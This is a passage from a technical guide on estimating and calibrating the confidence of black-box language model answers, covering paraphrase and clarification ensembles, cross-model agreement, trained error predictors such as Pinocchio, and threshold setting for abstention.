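Six wordings sampled once each did slightly better than one wording sampled 12 times, at about half the cost. Paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy, whereas the improvements from changing the temperature came with lower accuracy. *Just Rephrase It!* (Yang et al., 2024) also reports better calibration from rephrasing questions, using rules simple enough for a person to memorize. A developer who already pays for several samples can switch to paraphrases with one extra request.

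### Clarifying the question

Paraphrases are meant to keep the meaning of a question. Input clarification ensembling, which Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced, deliberately narrows it instead:

1. Ask a model for several clarifications of the question, each of which settles what the question leaves open.
2. Add each clarification to the question and sample several answers. Hou and colleagues sampled ten at a temperature of 0.5.
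3. Group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy for each clarification.
4. Apply the formula for splitting an ensemble's entropy, with the clarifications in place of the members.

The two parts of the total then swap roles. Disagreement between clarifications indicates ambiguity, so here the mutual information estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy that remains after clarification is attributed to ignorance. Suppose "the patent" could mean an American or a European one:

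| American patent | European patent | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1998 | Always 1997 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | Ambiguous question |
| 1998 or 1997, evenly | 1998 or 1997, evenly | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | Missing knowledge |

Sampling the original question would give an even split between the two years in both cases. With the clarifications, the developer can tell whether to ask the user which patent they mean or to look up the date.

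The scores need no labels, but they depend on finding the right clarifications. Hou and colleagues tested whether the method could identify ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, where the ambiguity is often subtle. Its AUROC was 0.717 with clarifications from GPT-4 and 0.898 with clarifications from the dataset's annotations. The best baseline scored 0.554, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

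The benefit was much smaller for detecting wrong answers. A version that used rephrasings scored 0.723 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.704 for asking the model how confident it was. With only 200 questions, a difference this small could be due to chance. Clarification is therefore most useful for deciding when to ask a follow-up question, which can offer the generated clarifications as options.

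### Learning weights for several instructions

Developers can also vary the instruction that accompanies every question, such as "Answer with a year only" or "Check the filing date before you answer". A Bayesian prompt ensemble gives each instruction a weight based on how well it performs on labeled examples. Bayes' rule sets the weights:

$$p(a_i \mid D) \propto p(a_i)\prod_{n} p(y_n \mid x_n, a_i).$$

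Here a_i is an instruction, D is the set of labeled examples, and p(y_n | x_n, a_i) is the probability that the model gives the right answer to example n under that instruction. An API user has to estimate this probability from repeated samples. With five instructions, 20 examples and ten samples for each pair, that takes 1,000 requests. For a new question, the user averages the answers with these weights.

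The weights can quickly favor one instruction. Suppose the model gives each right answer a probability of 0.8 under one instruction and 0.7 under another. After 20 examples, the odds in favor of the better instruction are (0.8/0.7)²⁰, or about 14 to 1. After 50 examples they are almost 800 to 1, and the ensemble is in effect a single prompt. This is correct Bayesian behavior, but the ensemble measures uncertainty about which instruction works best. The labeled examples can resolve that uncertainty even when the model doesn't know the answer to the next question.

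*Textual Bayes* (Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to prompts that nobody has written in advance. A language model proposes a revision of the current prompt. The algorithm then accepts the revision with a probability that depends on how well each version explains the labeled examples and on the user's prior beliefs, which the user can write in ordinary language. The accepted prompts approximate a sample from the posterior. Ross and colleagues report better accuracy and better uncertainty estimates on a range of benchmarks, and the method works with closed models. Most of the computation happens before deployment, because the algorithm tests each proposed prompt on the labeled examples.

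### Varied questions followed by discussion

DiverseAgentEntropy uses more varied questions and lets the answers influence one another. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, describe the procedure:

1. Generate four variants of the target question. One is a paraphrase, and the others approach the same fact from different angles, such as asking how Shanghai's city flower features in the city's branding.
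2. Give the original question and each variant to a separate copy of the same model, called an agent.
3. Pair agents that disagree about the target question. Each one sees the other's question and answer, and then keeps or revises its own answer.
4. Stop when all agree, when every agent has kept its answer for two rounds, or at a fixed limit.
5. Weight the final answers, giving less weight to agents that changed their minds often, and calculate the entropy.

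An agent that changed its answer in r of R rounds gets a weight proportional to R − r + 1. Suppose that over four rounds, three agents always answered 1998, a fourth changed once and settled on 1998, and a fifth changed three times and ended on 1997. The weights are 5, 5, 5, 4 and 2, so 1998 gets 19/21 of the total weight, or 0.90. The entropy is 0.31 nats, compared with 0.50 if every agent counted equally.

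The method needs no labels, but it takes about 25 requests per question, or about $0.43 at the GPT-6.1 Sol price used earlier. Across five datasets, its AUROC was 0.833 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.713 for Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.792 and 0.694 for semantic entropy from five samples. The gain was larger on obscure facts, where Claude's AUROC rose from 0.887 to 0.947.

However, more than half of the questions contained a false assumption, and on these the method was no better than asking the model whether its answer was true. Claude scored 0.802 with discussion and 0.800 with the simple question, while Llama scored 0.673 and 0.698.

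Discussion can also produce false agreement. Feng and colleagues examined 50 questions that the models could not answer. The agents ended up saying they didn't know in 54% of cases and kept disagreeing in 36%, but in the remaining 10% they converged on a wrong answer. The agents' final answers are not independent, so five matching answers after a discussion are weaker evidence than five matching answers before it.

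The table compares what the four methods require. The request counts leave out grouping the answers by meaning.

| Method | Labeled examples | Requests per question |
|---|---|---|
| SPUQ, five paraphrases | About 30, to choose settings | 7 |
| Clarification, three clarifications with ten samples each | None for the score | 31 |
| Five weighted instructions, one answer each | Needed to learn the weights | 5 |
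| DiverseAgentEntropy, five agents | None | About 25 |

### What disagreement between prompts measures

The members of a deep ensemble differ in what they learned, whereas paraphrased prompts all go to the same weights. If the answers to the paraphrases disagree, the model may not have learned the fact, so that small changes in wording change its guess, or it may have learned the fact but fail to retrieve it under some wordings.

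Feng and colleagues found many apparent retrieval failures. They looked only at questions where every agent eventually agreed on the right answer, which suggests that the model knew it. Before any discussion, 11% to 33% of the answers were wrong, depending on the dataset and model. In one case, a variant mentioned the Yangtze River Delta, and the model named the white peony, which is native to that region, as Shanghai's city flower instead of the white magnolia.

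Cox and colleagues separate the variance between wordings of a prompt from the variance within each wording, and call the former epistemic. If that label were right, the variance between wordings should predict errors better. On TriviaQA, with three wordings and four samples of each, it had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.863 for the variance within wordings. Trivia questions are mostly clear, so both probably reflect epistemic uncertainty to a similar degree.

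Some of the variance between wordings is also due to chance, because the averages of small samples differ even when the wording has no effect. Cox and colleagues estimate that chance alone accounts for about 1/n of the total variance when each wording gets n samples. With four samples, that is 25%. They measured 38.0% for the base version of Llama 2 and 40.7% for the chat version, so only the excess over 25% indicates sensitivity to wording. With one sample per wording, as in SPUQ, chance can't be separated from sensitivity to wording.

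Paraphrasing also helped the chat version more than the base version. With 12 samples per question, going from one wording to six raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version and from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. This suggests that paraphrasing partly makes up for a sensitivity to wording that post-training introduced. The evidence comes from one pair of small models from 2023, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for current models.

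Varying the worked examples in a prompt is an even poorer substitute for an ensemble. Hou and colleagues treated five sets of examples as five ensemble members and applied the usual formula. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions.

The interpretation of disagreement depends on whether the change to the prompt kept its meaning or narrowed it, not on the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues attribute disagreement between paraphrases to epistemic uncertainty, while Hou and colleagues attribute disagreement between clarifications to aleatoric uncertainty. The safest interpretation of disagreement between paraphrases is that the answer depends on the wording, which is a good reason not to trust the answer. Agreement rules out only an accident of wording, because a model that learned a wrong year from its training text can repeat it for every paraphrase.

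### Asking different models

Comparing models from different developers is closer to using a deep ensemble, because each model was trained separately. The user sends the same question to every model, groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they agree.

*CUSP* (2026) applies this to models that process both images and text. It estimates each model's distribution over groups of answers, then averages these distributions and splits the entropy of the result using the deep-ensemble formula. The part that measures disagreement between the models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The calculation needs only text outputs, so an API user can do it.

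Some comparisons between models need access to each model's next-token probabilities. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), for example, runs two models over the same chain of reasoning and counts the tokens at which their predictions diverge strongly. It sets the threshold for strong divergence separately for each model family, because some families disagree more than others. The same caution applies to text answers, because a level of disagreement that is unusual for one pair of models may be normal for another.

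Models differ in design, data and post-training, so they are not draws from one posterior. Bayesian theory doesn't determine how much weight each should get. Suppose a strong model gives 1998 a probability of 99%, and a weak model splits its probability evenly between 1998 and 1997. The strong model's entropy is 0.056 nats, but the entropy of their average is 0.568 nats. Most of this uncertainty comes from the weak model's even split, which is little evidence of whether the strong model is right.

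MUSE, a method from 2025, addresses this problem by using Jensen–Shannon divergence to choose a subset of models, whose predictions it then aggregates. Its experiments covered questions with two possible answers, where the models' outputs are easy to compare. A simpler precaution is to leave out any model that is much less accurate than the others on the developer's own questions.

### How independent the models' errors are

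Agreement between two models is strong evidence that an answer is correct only if the models tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, tested more than 350 models for shared errors. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong options at random on four-option questions would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when from different developers.

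The effect is easy to calculate for two models that are each right 80% of the time. If each has an error rate e and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e).$$

| Relationship between the models' errors | Both right | Same wrong answer | Accuracy when they agree | First model's errors that agreement hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent; wrong answers match a third of the time | 64% | 1.3% | 98% | 7% |
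| ρ = 0.5; wrong answers match 60% of the time | 72% | 7.2% | 91% | 36% |
| Identical answers | 80% | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, so developers should measure the real figure. They can put a few hundred labeled questions to both models and count how often both are wrong. If the models' error rates are e₁ and e₂, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}.$$

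They should also count how often the two models give the same wrong answer, because those are the errors that a comparison can't detect.

### Having a second model check the first

A second model can answer the question itself or judge the first model's answer. For short facts, answering without seeing the first answer is better, because chat models tend to give high ratings to whatever answer they are shown. A judge may therefore approve a wrong year that it would not have produced itself. Judging is more practical when the answer is long or many answers are acceptable.

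SAC³, a method from 2023, asks the original model rephrased versions of a question and also queries a second model. This can catch errors that the original model repeats however the question is phrased, as long as the second model doesn't share them.

A second model is most useful when the first model's samples all agree, because disagreement already marks an answer as doubtful. Consulting the second model only when the samples disagree saves money but misses these cases. If there isn't enough money to check every answer, it makes sense to spend some of it on a random selection of the unanimous ones.

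### Combining signals

Agreement and stated confidence can fail in different ways. A model may repeat a wrong answer but express doubt when asked about it, or state 95% confidence in an answer it gives only half the time. Three methods combine the two signals with fixed formulas.

BSDetector samples several answers and measures how consistent they are with the answer in question. It then asks the model whether that answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain, and turns the reply into a number from 0 to 1. The final confidence is

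$$C = 0.7 \times \text{consistency} + 0.3 \times \text{self-reflection}.$$

If the answer 1998 has a consistency of 0.6 and a self-reflection score of 0.75, its confidence is 0.42 + 0.225, or 0.645. Because consistency has a weight of 0.7, an answer that the model always repeats scores at least 0.7, even if the model calls it incorrect every time it is asked. A developer who sees that combination should send the answer to a reviewer, whatever its confidence score.

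SteerConf changes the instruction about confidence. It asks the same question several times, with prompts that range from very cautious to very confident, and records an answer and a stated confidence each time. It then multiplies three numbers:

$$C = \text{mean stated confidence} \times \text{stability} \times \text{answer agreement}.$$

Stability is 1 when all the stated numbers are the same, and falls as they spread out. Suppose five prompts produce a mean confidence of 0.77 and a stability of 0.83, and four of the five answers agree. The result is 0.77 × 0.83 × 0.8, or 0.51. Stability and agreement can't exceed 1, so the method can't raise the mean stated confidence. This helps with an overconfident model, but makes calibration worse on easy questions where the model is underconfident.

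DiNCo, short for distractor-normalized coherence, tests whether the model would be equally confident in a different answer. It generates rival answers, asks for the model's confidence in each one separately, and divides the original confidence by the total:

$$C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{c_0}{c_0 + \sum_j w_j c_j}.$$

Here c₀ is the stated confidence in the answer, c_j is the stated confidence in rival j, and w_j reflects how far the rival contradicts the answer. Suppose the model gives 1998 a confidence of 0.9 and, in a separate request, gives 1997 a confidence of 0.6. The two years fully contradict each other, so w_j is 1 and the result is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. A rival such as "12 May 1998" has a weight near zero because it doesn't contradict "1998".

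DiNCo then averages this number with self-consistency. The final confidence is 0.6 if six of ten samples gave 1998, and 0.8 if all ten did.

The division corrects for a model's tendency to rate every claim highly. If the model gives each of four competing options a confidence of 0.93, each one ends up at 0.25. The division should be applied only when the total exceeds 1, because otherwise an answer with a stated confidence of 0.3 and no rivals would rise to 1.

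In Wang and Zhang's benchmark, combined methods performed well under most conditions, but no method was always best. They rate the cost of BSDetector and DiNCo as medium and that of DiverseAgentEntropy as high. The fixed formulas need no labeled examples, but their scores between 0 and 1 are not necessarily calibrated probabilities. DiNCo also depends on the model assigning some confidence to the right answer when it appears as an alternative. If the model gives 1997 high confidence and the correct year, 1998, a confidence close to zero, the division barely lowers the wrong year's score.

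## Training a separate model to predict errors

BSDetector weights consistency at 0.7 and self-reflection at 0.3 for every model and every task. A developer with graded answers can learn weights that suit their own task, or train a model to estimate from an answer's text whether it is right. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect questions like those the application will receive.
2. Send them to the target model, whose errors the developer wants to detect, and save its answers.
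3. Grade each answer as right (1) or wrong (0).
4. Train a second model, the predictor, to estimate the probability that an answer is right.
5. Run the predictor on each new answer and use its output as the confidence score.

This works with black-box access, because the developer only needs to control the predictor's weights.

### Predictors that use sampled answers

The simplest predictor is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

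$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-(b + \sum_j w_j x_j)\bigr)}.$$

The x_j are the features, and training sets the weights w_j and the constant b. Suppose the features are self-consistency and the number of groups, with weights of 5 and −0.4, and that b = −2. The patent example, with a self-consistency of 0.6 and three groups, has a sum of −0.2 and a probability of 0.45. If all ten answers agreed, the probability would be 0.93.

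Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, use eleven features. They sample answers to the original prompt and to four altered versions, which paraphrase it, reorder its sentences, repeat a sentence or remove common words such as "the". For each of the five sets of answers, they count the groups of answers with the same meaning and measure the average overlap in wording, which gives ten features. The eleventh measures whether parts of a single answer contradict each other.

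With 1,000 graded examples, the predictor had a higher AUROC than every sampling or stated-confidence baseline on all 16 combinations of four models and four question sets. For GPT-4, its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for the best baseline. The advantage remained when the baselines used the same number of requests. However, the automatic grading could mark wrong answers as correct, because it accepted any answer with a ROUGE score (a measure of word overlap with the reference) above 0.3. For example, "12 May 1997" would pass when the reference is "12 May 1998", because two of the three words match.

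*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) adds the target model's record on similar questions as an input. For each new question, the method finds the 20 most similar graded questions and counts how many the model answered correctly. A logistic regression or a random forest (an average of many decision trees) combines this record with the stated confidence and scores from 21 sampled answers. The table gives AUROC for GPT-4.1.

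| Questions | Stated confidence | Best sampling score | Trained predictor | Trained predictor without sampling scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.747 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.894 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.667 |

Stated confidence worked better than sampling on the two multiple-choice sets, CommonsenseQA and SciQ, and sampling worked better on SimpleQA. The predictor beat both on every set, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance which signal suits the task. Without the sampling scores, the predictor was only slightly better than stated confidence at ranking answers.

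### APRICOT

*Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduces APRICOT, which needs only one answer per question at run time. The method fine-tunes DeBERTa, a small language model, on the text of about 12,000 questions and answers. It groups similar questions and trains DeBERTa to predict the target model's accuracy on each group, rather than each answer's grade of 1 or 0. For example, one group contains three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an imperial pint. If the target model got two right, DeBERTa would be trained to predict 0.67 for all three answers, including the wrong one. Most groups are small, so an answer's own grade still has a large effect on the value DeBERTa is trained to predict.

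The table shows the results for GPT-3.5.

| Score | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: Brier | TriviaQA: ECE | CoQA: AUROC | CoQA: Brier | CoQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Predictor trained on grades of 1 and 0 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Predictor trained on group accuracy | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

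APRICOT is clearly useful on CoQA, but much less so on TriviaQA. GPT-3.5 got 85% of the trivia questions right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.85 would result in a Brier score of about 0.13, almost as good as APRICOT's 0.12.

When Mbacke and colleagues ran APRICOT on GPT-4.1 with its default settings, its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Its ECE on SciQ was 0.966, so its confidence scores were near one end of the scale and GPT-4.1's accuracy was near the other. These results look more like failed training than a limit of the method. Mbacke and colleagues accept that tuning would probably help, and Ulmer and colleagues had tuned the training settings separately for each model and dataset. A developer should therefore check any fine-tuned predictor on graded answers that weren't used to train it.

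### Imitating the target model

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, avoid the need for grades during training. They train a small open model, the proxy, to imitate the target model, and then read the proxy's uncertainty about the target's answers:

1. Send 100 prompts to the target model several times and keep ten answers to each, choosing those that agree best with one another.
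2. Fine-tune the proxy to write similar answers. At the same time, train a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the proxy's answers from the target's, and penalize the proxy when it succeeds.
3. Feed each new answer from the target model to the proxy, and read the proxy's raw scores for possible tokens at each position.
4. Calculate an aleatoric and an epistemic term for each token, multiply them, and average the result over the most uncertain tokens.

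The epistemic term uses the K highest raw scores, z_k:

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\max(0, z_k) + 1\bigr)}.$$

High scores count as evidence and lower the uncertainty. But adding the same number to every score changes EU without changing any of the token probabilities. Ordinary language-model training depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't ensure that high raw scores reflect knowledge.

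With GPT-4 as the target, a proxy with 3 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.808 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best sampling baseline scored 0.661. The same small model scored 0.778 without imitation training, so about four fifths of the proxy's advantage over the baseline came from using another model to score GPT-4's answers. The remaining 0.030 is similar to the reported variation of 0.028 in the trained proxy's score. Developers should therefore test how well an unmodified small model detects the target's errors before training a proxy.

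### Pinocchio

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained Pinocchio on the graded answers of seven target models at once: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-397B. The training set has 32,419 answers to questions from 20 benchmarks, nine with text only and eleven with images. The researchers favored benchmarks where strong models get 20% to 80% of the questions right, because such models make few errors on easier ones. Code graded the answers on 15 benchmarks, and GPT-5-mini graded the other five.

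One error predictor is a version of Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters that accepts text and images, fine-tuned with LoRA. Its input contains the question, the target model's answer, and optionally the names of the benchmark and the target model. It judges whether the answer is correct by choosing between "Yes" and "No", and the probability of "Yes" is the confidence score. Scoring an answer takes about 0.1 seconds on one GPU and needs no further requests to the target model.

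The main test used 1,953 new answers. All answers to the same question were kept together in either the training set or the test set, so Pinocchio was not trained on any of the test questions.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence after Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
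| Stated confidence combined with answer length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio was much better than the other methods at ranking answers, but it was less well calibrated than recalibrated stated confidence. Its Brier score was still lower because its better ranking more than made up for the poorer calibration. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which use graded answers to correct stated confidence, also work on Pinocchio. In a related test on three target models, Platt scaling with 100 graded answers per model reduced Pinocchio's average ECE from 0.103 to 0.064.

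The ranking comparison favors Pinocchio because Pinocchio receives the benchmark's name, which indicates how hard the question is likely to be. The target models correctly answered 17% of the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 88% of the questions in MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Calculated from the published results, scoring each answer only by the average accuracy on its benchmark would give an AUROC of about 0.75 on this test, well above the best baseline's 0.649.

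Removing the names of the benchmark and target model lowered Pinocchio's AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the model's name lowered it to 0.850, so most of the loss came from removing the benchmark's name. Real users' questions don't come with a benchmark name, so 0.813 is more realistic for a varied mix of questions. For an application with one kind of question, the AUROC within a single benchmark is a better guide. It averaged 0.793, ranging from 0.557 on the image questions in Humanity's Last Exam to 0.958 on LiveBench, a regularly updated set of reasoning, mathematics and coding questions.

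The published per-model results for the main test cover only GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, so the comparison with stated confidence may not hold for stronger models. On new answers from the four stronger models in the training mix, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.856 and an ECE of 0.131.

### Models that Pinocchio had not seen

Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.814 on thirteen models absent from its training data. It ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released after Pinocchio was trained. Including weaker models in the training data was essential. With answers from only the four strongest models, AUROC averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen models. Adding GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814.

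The probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. The table shows the results for four unseen open models, with Platt scaling based on 100 graded answers.

| Target model | AUROC | ECE before recalibration | ECE after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 |

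A raw score of 0.8 from Pinocchio could therefore be far from the true accuracy for a new model.

New kinds of question are also a problem. When Hayes and colleagues left five benchmarks at a time out of training, AUROC was almost the same on the excluded benchmarks (0.875) as on the included ones (0.877). But similar benchmarks often remained in the training data. For example, one round excluded two sets of visual mathematics questions but kept a third. When they left out whole subject areas, which was a harder test, ranking became worse and ECE was 0.271. Platt scaling with about 100 graded answers from the new area reduced ECE to 0.050 but could not restore the ranking.

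### Sampling methods on hard questions

To compare directly with sampling, Hayes and colleagues drew ten answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They used 100 questions from each of seven hard text benchmarks, and Llama got 21% of them right. The last column of the table is the average of the published AUROCs for the individual benchmarks.

| Method | AUROC, all 700 questions together | Average AUROC within benchmarks |
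|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.476 | 0.474 |
| Self-consistency | 0.477 | 0.480 |
| Best graph measure | 0.553 | 0.576 |
| SPUQ | 0.482 | 0.611 |
| LofreeCP, a conformal method | 0.574 | 0.632 |
| Pinocchio | 0.811 | 0.745 |

The sampling methods were close to chance on the full set, and more samples did not help. Semantic entropy scored 0.477 with 40 answers instead of ten. The researchers suggest this was because Llama often repeated the same wrong reasoning and because the NLI model, trained on short sentences, couldn't reliably group answers several paragraphs long. On TriviaQA, which has short-answer questions, semantic entropy scored 0.740 using the same code.

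A developer can at least partly avoid the second problem by extracting the final answers and comparing only those, as Arana and colleagues did. The test is good evidence against using standard semantic entropy on long reasoning, but much weaker evidence against measuring agreement between final answers.

The result for all 700 questions also exaggerates Pinocchio's advantage. The benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that a score based only on Llama's accuracy on each one would have an AUROC of 0.81, the same as Pinocchio's. Within benchmarks, Pinocchio still did better on average, mainly because of large leads on LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam. On chemistry and graduate-level science questions, no method had an AUROC above 0.60. The averages are imprecise because Llama got only two to six questions right on three of the benchmarks.

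### Question difficulty or signs of error

A predictor can detect hard questions, signs of error in the answer, or both. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, APRICOT achieved an AUROC of 0.71 from the question alone and 0.72 with the answer included, so it had mostly learned which questions were hard. On CoQA, where the answer should match a passage, including the answer raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82.

A predictor that detects only difficulty can't choose between two answers to the same question. Hayes and colleagues tested whether Pinocchio can, using 397 questions that some target models got right and others got wrong. Its average AUROC within these questions was 0.726, compared with 0.5 for any score based only on the question. The average fell to 0.705 when they swapped answers between models but kept the original model's name in the input. Pinocchio therefore uses the answer, although it may partly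 be recognizing the writing style of a more accurate model. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" changed AUROC by less than 0.02.

Some predictors also use their own knowledge of the subject. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge answers from both models. Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. This suggests that a model has little advantage in predicting its own errors, so a developer can choose any suitable model as the predictor.

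Stored knowledge seems to matter less for Pinocchio. A version with 0.8 billion parameters, which can store far fewer facts, scored 0.861 on text answers, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter version scored on text and images. But if the target model gives 1997 instead of 1998 in an otherwise identical sentence about the patent, a predictor that hasn't stored the date would probably score the two answers about the same. Pinocchio's most confident mistakes were concentrated in visual tasks, where the target model misread an image but described it plausibly.

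### What labels cost

The methods differ in how many graded answers they need and how often they query the target model.

| Method | Graded answers used | Answers sampled per new question |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on eleven features | 1,000 | About 25 |
| Similar questions combined with other scores | 4,326 to 10,000, including those for testing | 21 |
| APRICOT | About 12,000 | 1 |
| Imitation by a proxy | None for training | 1 |
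| Pinocchio, trained from scratch | 32,419 | 1 |
| Pinocchio, already trained | About 100 for recalibration | 1 |

Error predictors often lose little performance when trained on fewer labels. With 250 graded answers instead of 1,000, the AUROC of Pedapati and colleagues' predictor for GPT-4 fell by 0.02 to 0.04. Pinocchio reached 96% of its full performance with 5,000 examples and 91% with 2,000.

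Grading is cheap when an answer key exists and code can compare the answers with it. Otherwise it may be the largest cost. If an expert earns $60 an hour and needs two minutes per answer, each label costs $2. Recalibrating an existing predictor with 100 labels would cost $200, and training a new one with 5,000 labels $10,000. At the earlier price of $0.017 per answer, $10,000 would pay for nine extra samples on each of about 65,000 questions. A predictor that needs only one answer per question is therefore most attractive for applications with many questions.

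Labels from other models can reduce the amount of new labeling required. Xiao and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter predictor on the graded answers of eight models. Its AUROC for Gemma3-27B was 0.865, compared with 0.811 for a predictor trained only on Gemma's answers. The shared predictor was trained on about eight times as many examples, which may explain part of the gain. It transferred less well to new datasets than to new models, but after recalibration with 5% of the new dataset, or about 700 answers, its ECE and accuracy matched those of a predictor trained on that dataset.

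When a provider replaces the target model, the old labels can still help rank the new model's answers. But the new model's accuracy may be different, so the developer should grade a fresh sample before relying on the probabilities.

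## Setting probabilities and thresholds from labelled examples

A developer can use graded answers to convert a raw score into a probability, or to set the score below which the application declines to answer. Both methods work with any score, even a poorly calibrated one. The questions should be a random sample of those users ask, and the answers should be generated with the same model, prompt, sampling settings and number of samples that the application uses.

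### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling is logistic regression on the graded answers, with the raw score as its only feature. Baeldung, a site of programming tutorials, gives it as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(Af+B)},$$

where f is the raw score and p is the probability that the answer is right. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, software finds the A and B that minimize

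$$-\sum_i \bigl[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm merges groups of answers that break this rule:

1. Group the graded answers by score and calculate the share of right answers in each group.
2. If a group has a lower share than the group just below it, merge the two and recalculate.
3. Repeat until the shares never fall as the score rises.
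4. Give each new answer the share of the group that its score belongs to.

The table shows the results of both methods on 100 invented answers, 20 at each level of self-consistency. Platt scaling gives A = −5.33 and B = 3.66.

| Self-consistency | Right answers out of 20 | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
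| 0.9 | 15 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 18 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The difference in the last row can change whether the developer should check unanimous answers. If an undetected error costs $20 and a check costs $2, a check is worthwhile whenever the probability of being right is below 0.9. Platt scaling puts unanimous answers below that threshold, so the developer should check them, while isotonic regression puts them exactly at 0.9, where checking and not checking have the same expected cost. There is too little data to tell which method is right, because 18 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 68% to 99%.

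Platt scaling learns only two numbers, and about 100 graded answers were enough to remove most of Pinocchio's calibration error on new models. Isotonic regression needs more examples. The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, advises against it with far fewer than 1,000 because it tends to overfit. A developer with 100 to 300 labels should therefore start with Platt scaling and check the result on answers that weren't used to fit it.

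Neither method changes the ranking much. Platt scaling keeps every answer in the same order as long as A is negative, so AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can create ties. In the example, merging the groups at 0.7 and 0.8 raises AUROC from 0.697 to 0.706 because the raw score had ranked those two groups in the wrong order. No correction can separate the two wrong answers at 1.0 from the 18 right ones with the same score.

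Ranking therefore matters most, as Lin and colleagues concluded. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) supports this with a comparison of ordinary classifiers. Neural networks were well calibrated before correction, but boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities after correction.

### Choosing when to abstain

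Selective answering means that the application answers only when the confidence score reaches a threshold. Suppose a developer has graded 300 answers and is considering these thresholds:

| Minimum self-consistency | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 120 (40%) | 4 | 3.3% | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| 0.9 | 180 (60%) | 9 | 5.0% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
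| 0.8 | 220 (73%) | 18 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 13.5% |

The observed error rate may be low by luck, so the developer also needs an upper bound. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate p at which so few errors would occur only 5% of the time. For w wrong answers out of n, it solves

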